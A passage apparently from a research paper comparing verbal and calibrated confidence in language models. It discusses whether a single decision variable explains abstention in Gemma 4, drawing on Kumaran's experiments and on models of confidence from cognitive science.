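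The first bias also affects the comparison between the two kinds of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues measured verbal confidence while the model could see its answer, and calibrated confidence while it could not. Some of the difference between the two may therefore come from seeing the answer rather than from evaluating it differently. Researchers could test this by showing the model its answer, measuring the probabilities of the four options again, and checking whether verbal confidence still adds information beyond these probabilities.

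### Whether one decision variable is enough

Kepecs and Mainen's definition of confidence does not depend on how many signals produce it. The single-reading model is more restrictive, because in it the decision-maker judges its choice using only the distance from the boundary. Language models do not seem to fit this model, because a direction specific to verbal confidence also affected how often Gemma 4 abstained.

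This does not require a separate evaluator. Once a model has written an answer, it processes that answer through all its layers, so the line break may simply hold the result of further processing of the same evidence, as in first-order models of confidence where evidence keeps arriving after the choice. Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer looks more like Fleming and Daw's second-order calculation, in which the choice itself counts as evidence, but an ideal observer should give its own choice only as much weight as it warrants.

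The answer-logit difference can therefore describe how a model chooses an answer without fully predicting when it will withhold it. A better account would have one variable for the choice and a later, partly related one for the confidence rating and the decision to abstain. The second variable would improve the model's decisions only if it contained extra information about correctness. The multiple-choice experiments gave little evidence that it did, because verbal confidence predicted correctness no better than chance once Kumaran had removed what it shared with calibrated confidence. On those questions, the second variable probably made abstention less accurate, much as random reporting errors make people's confidence ratings a poorer guide to whether they are right.
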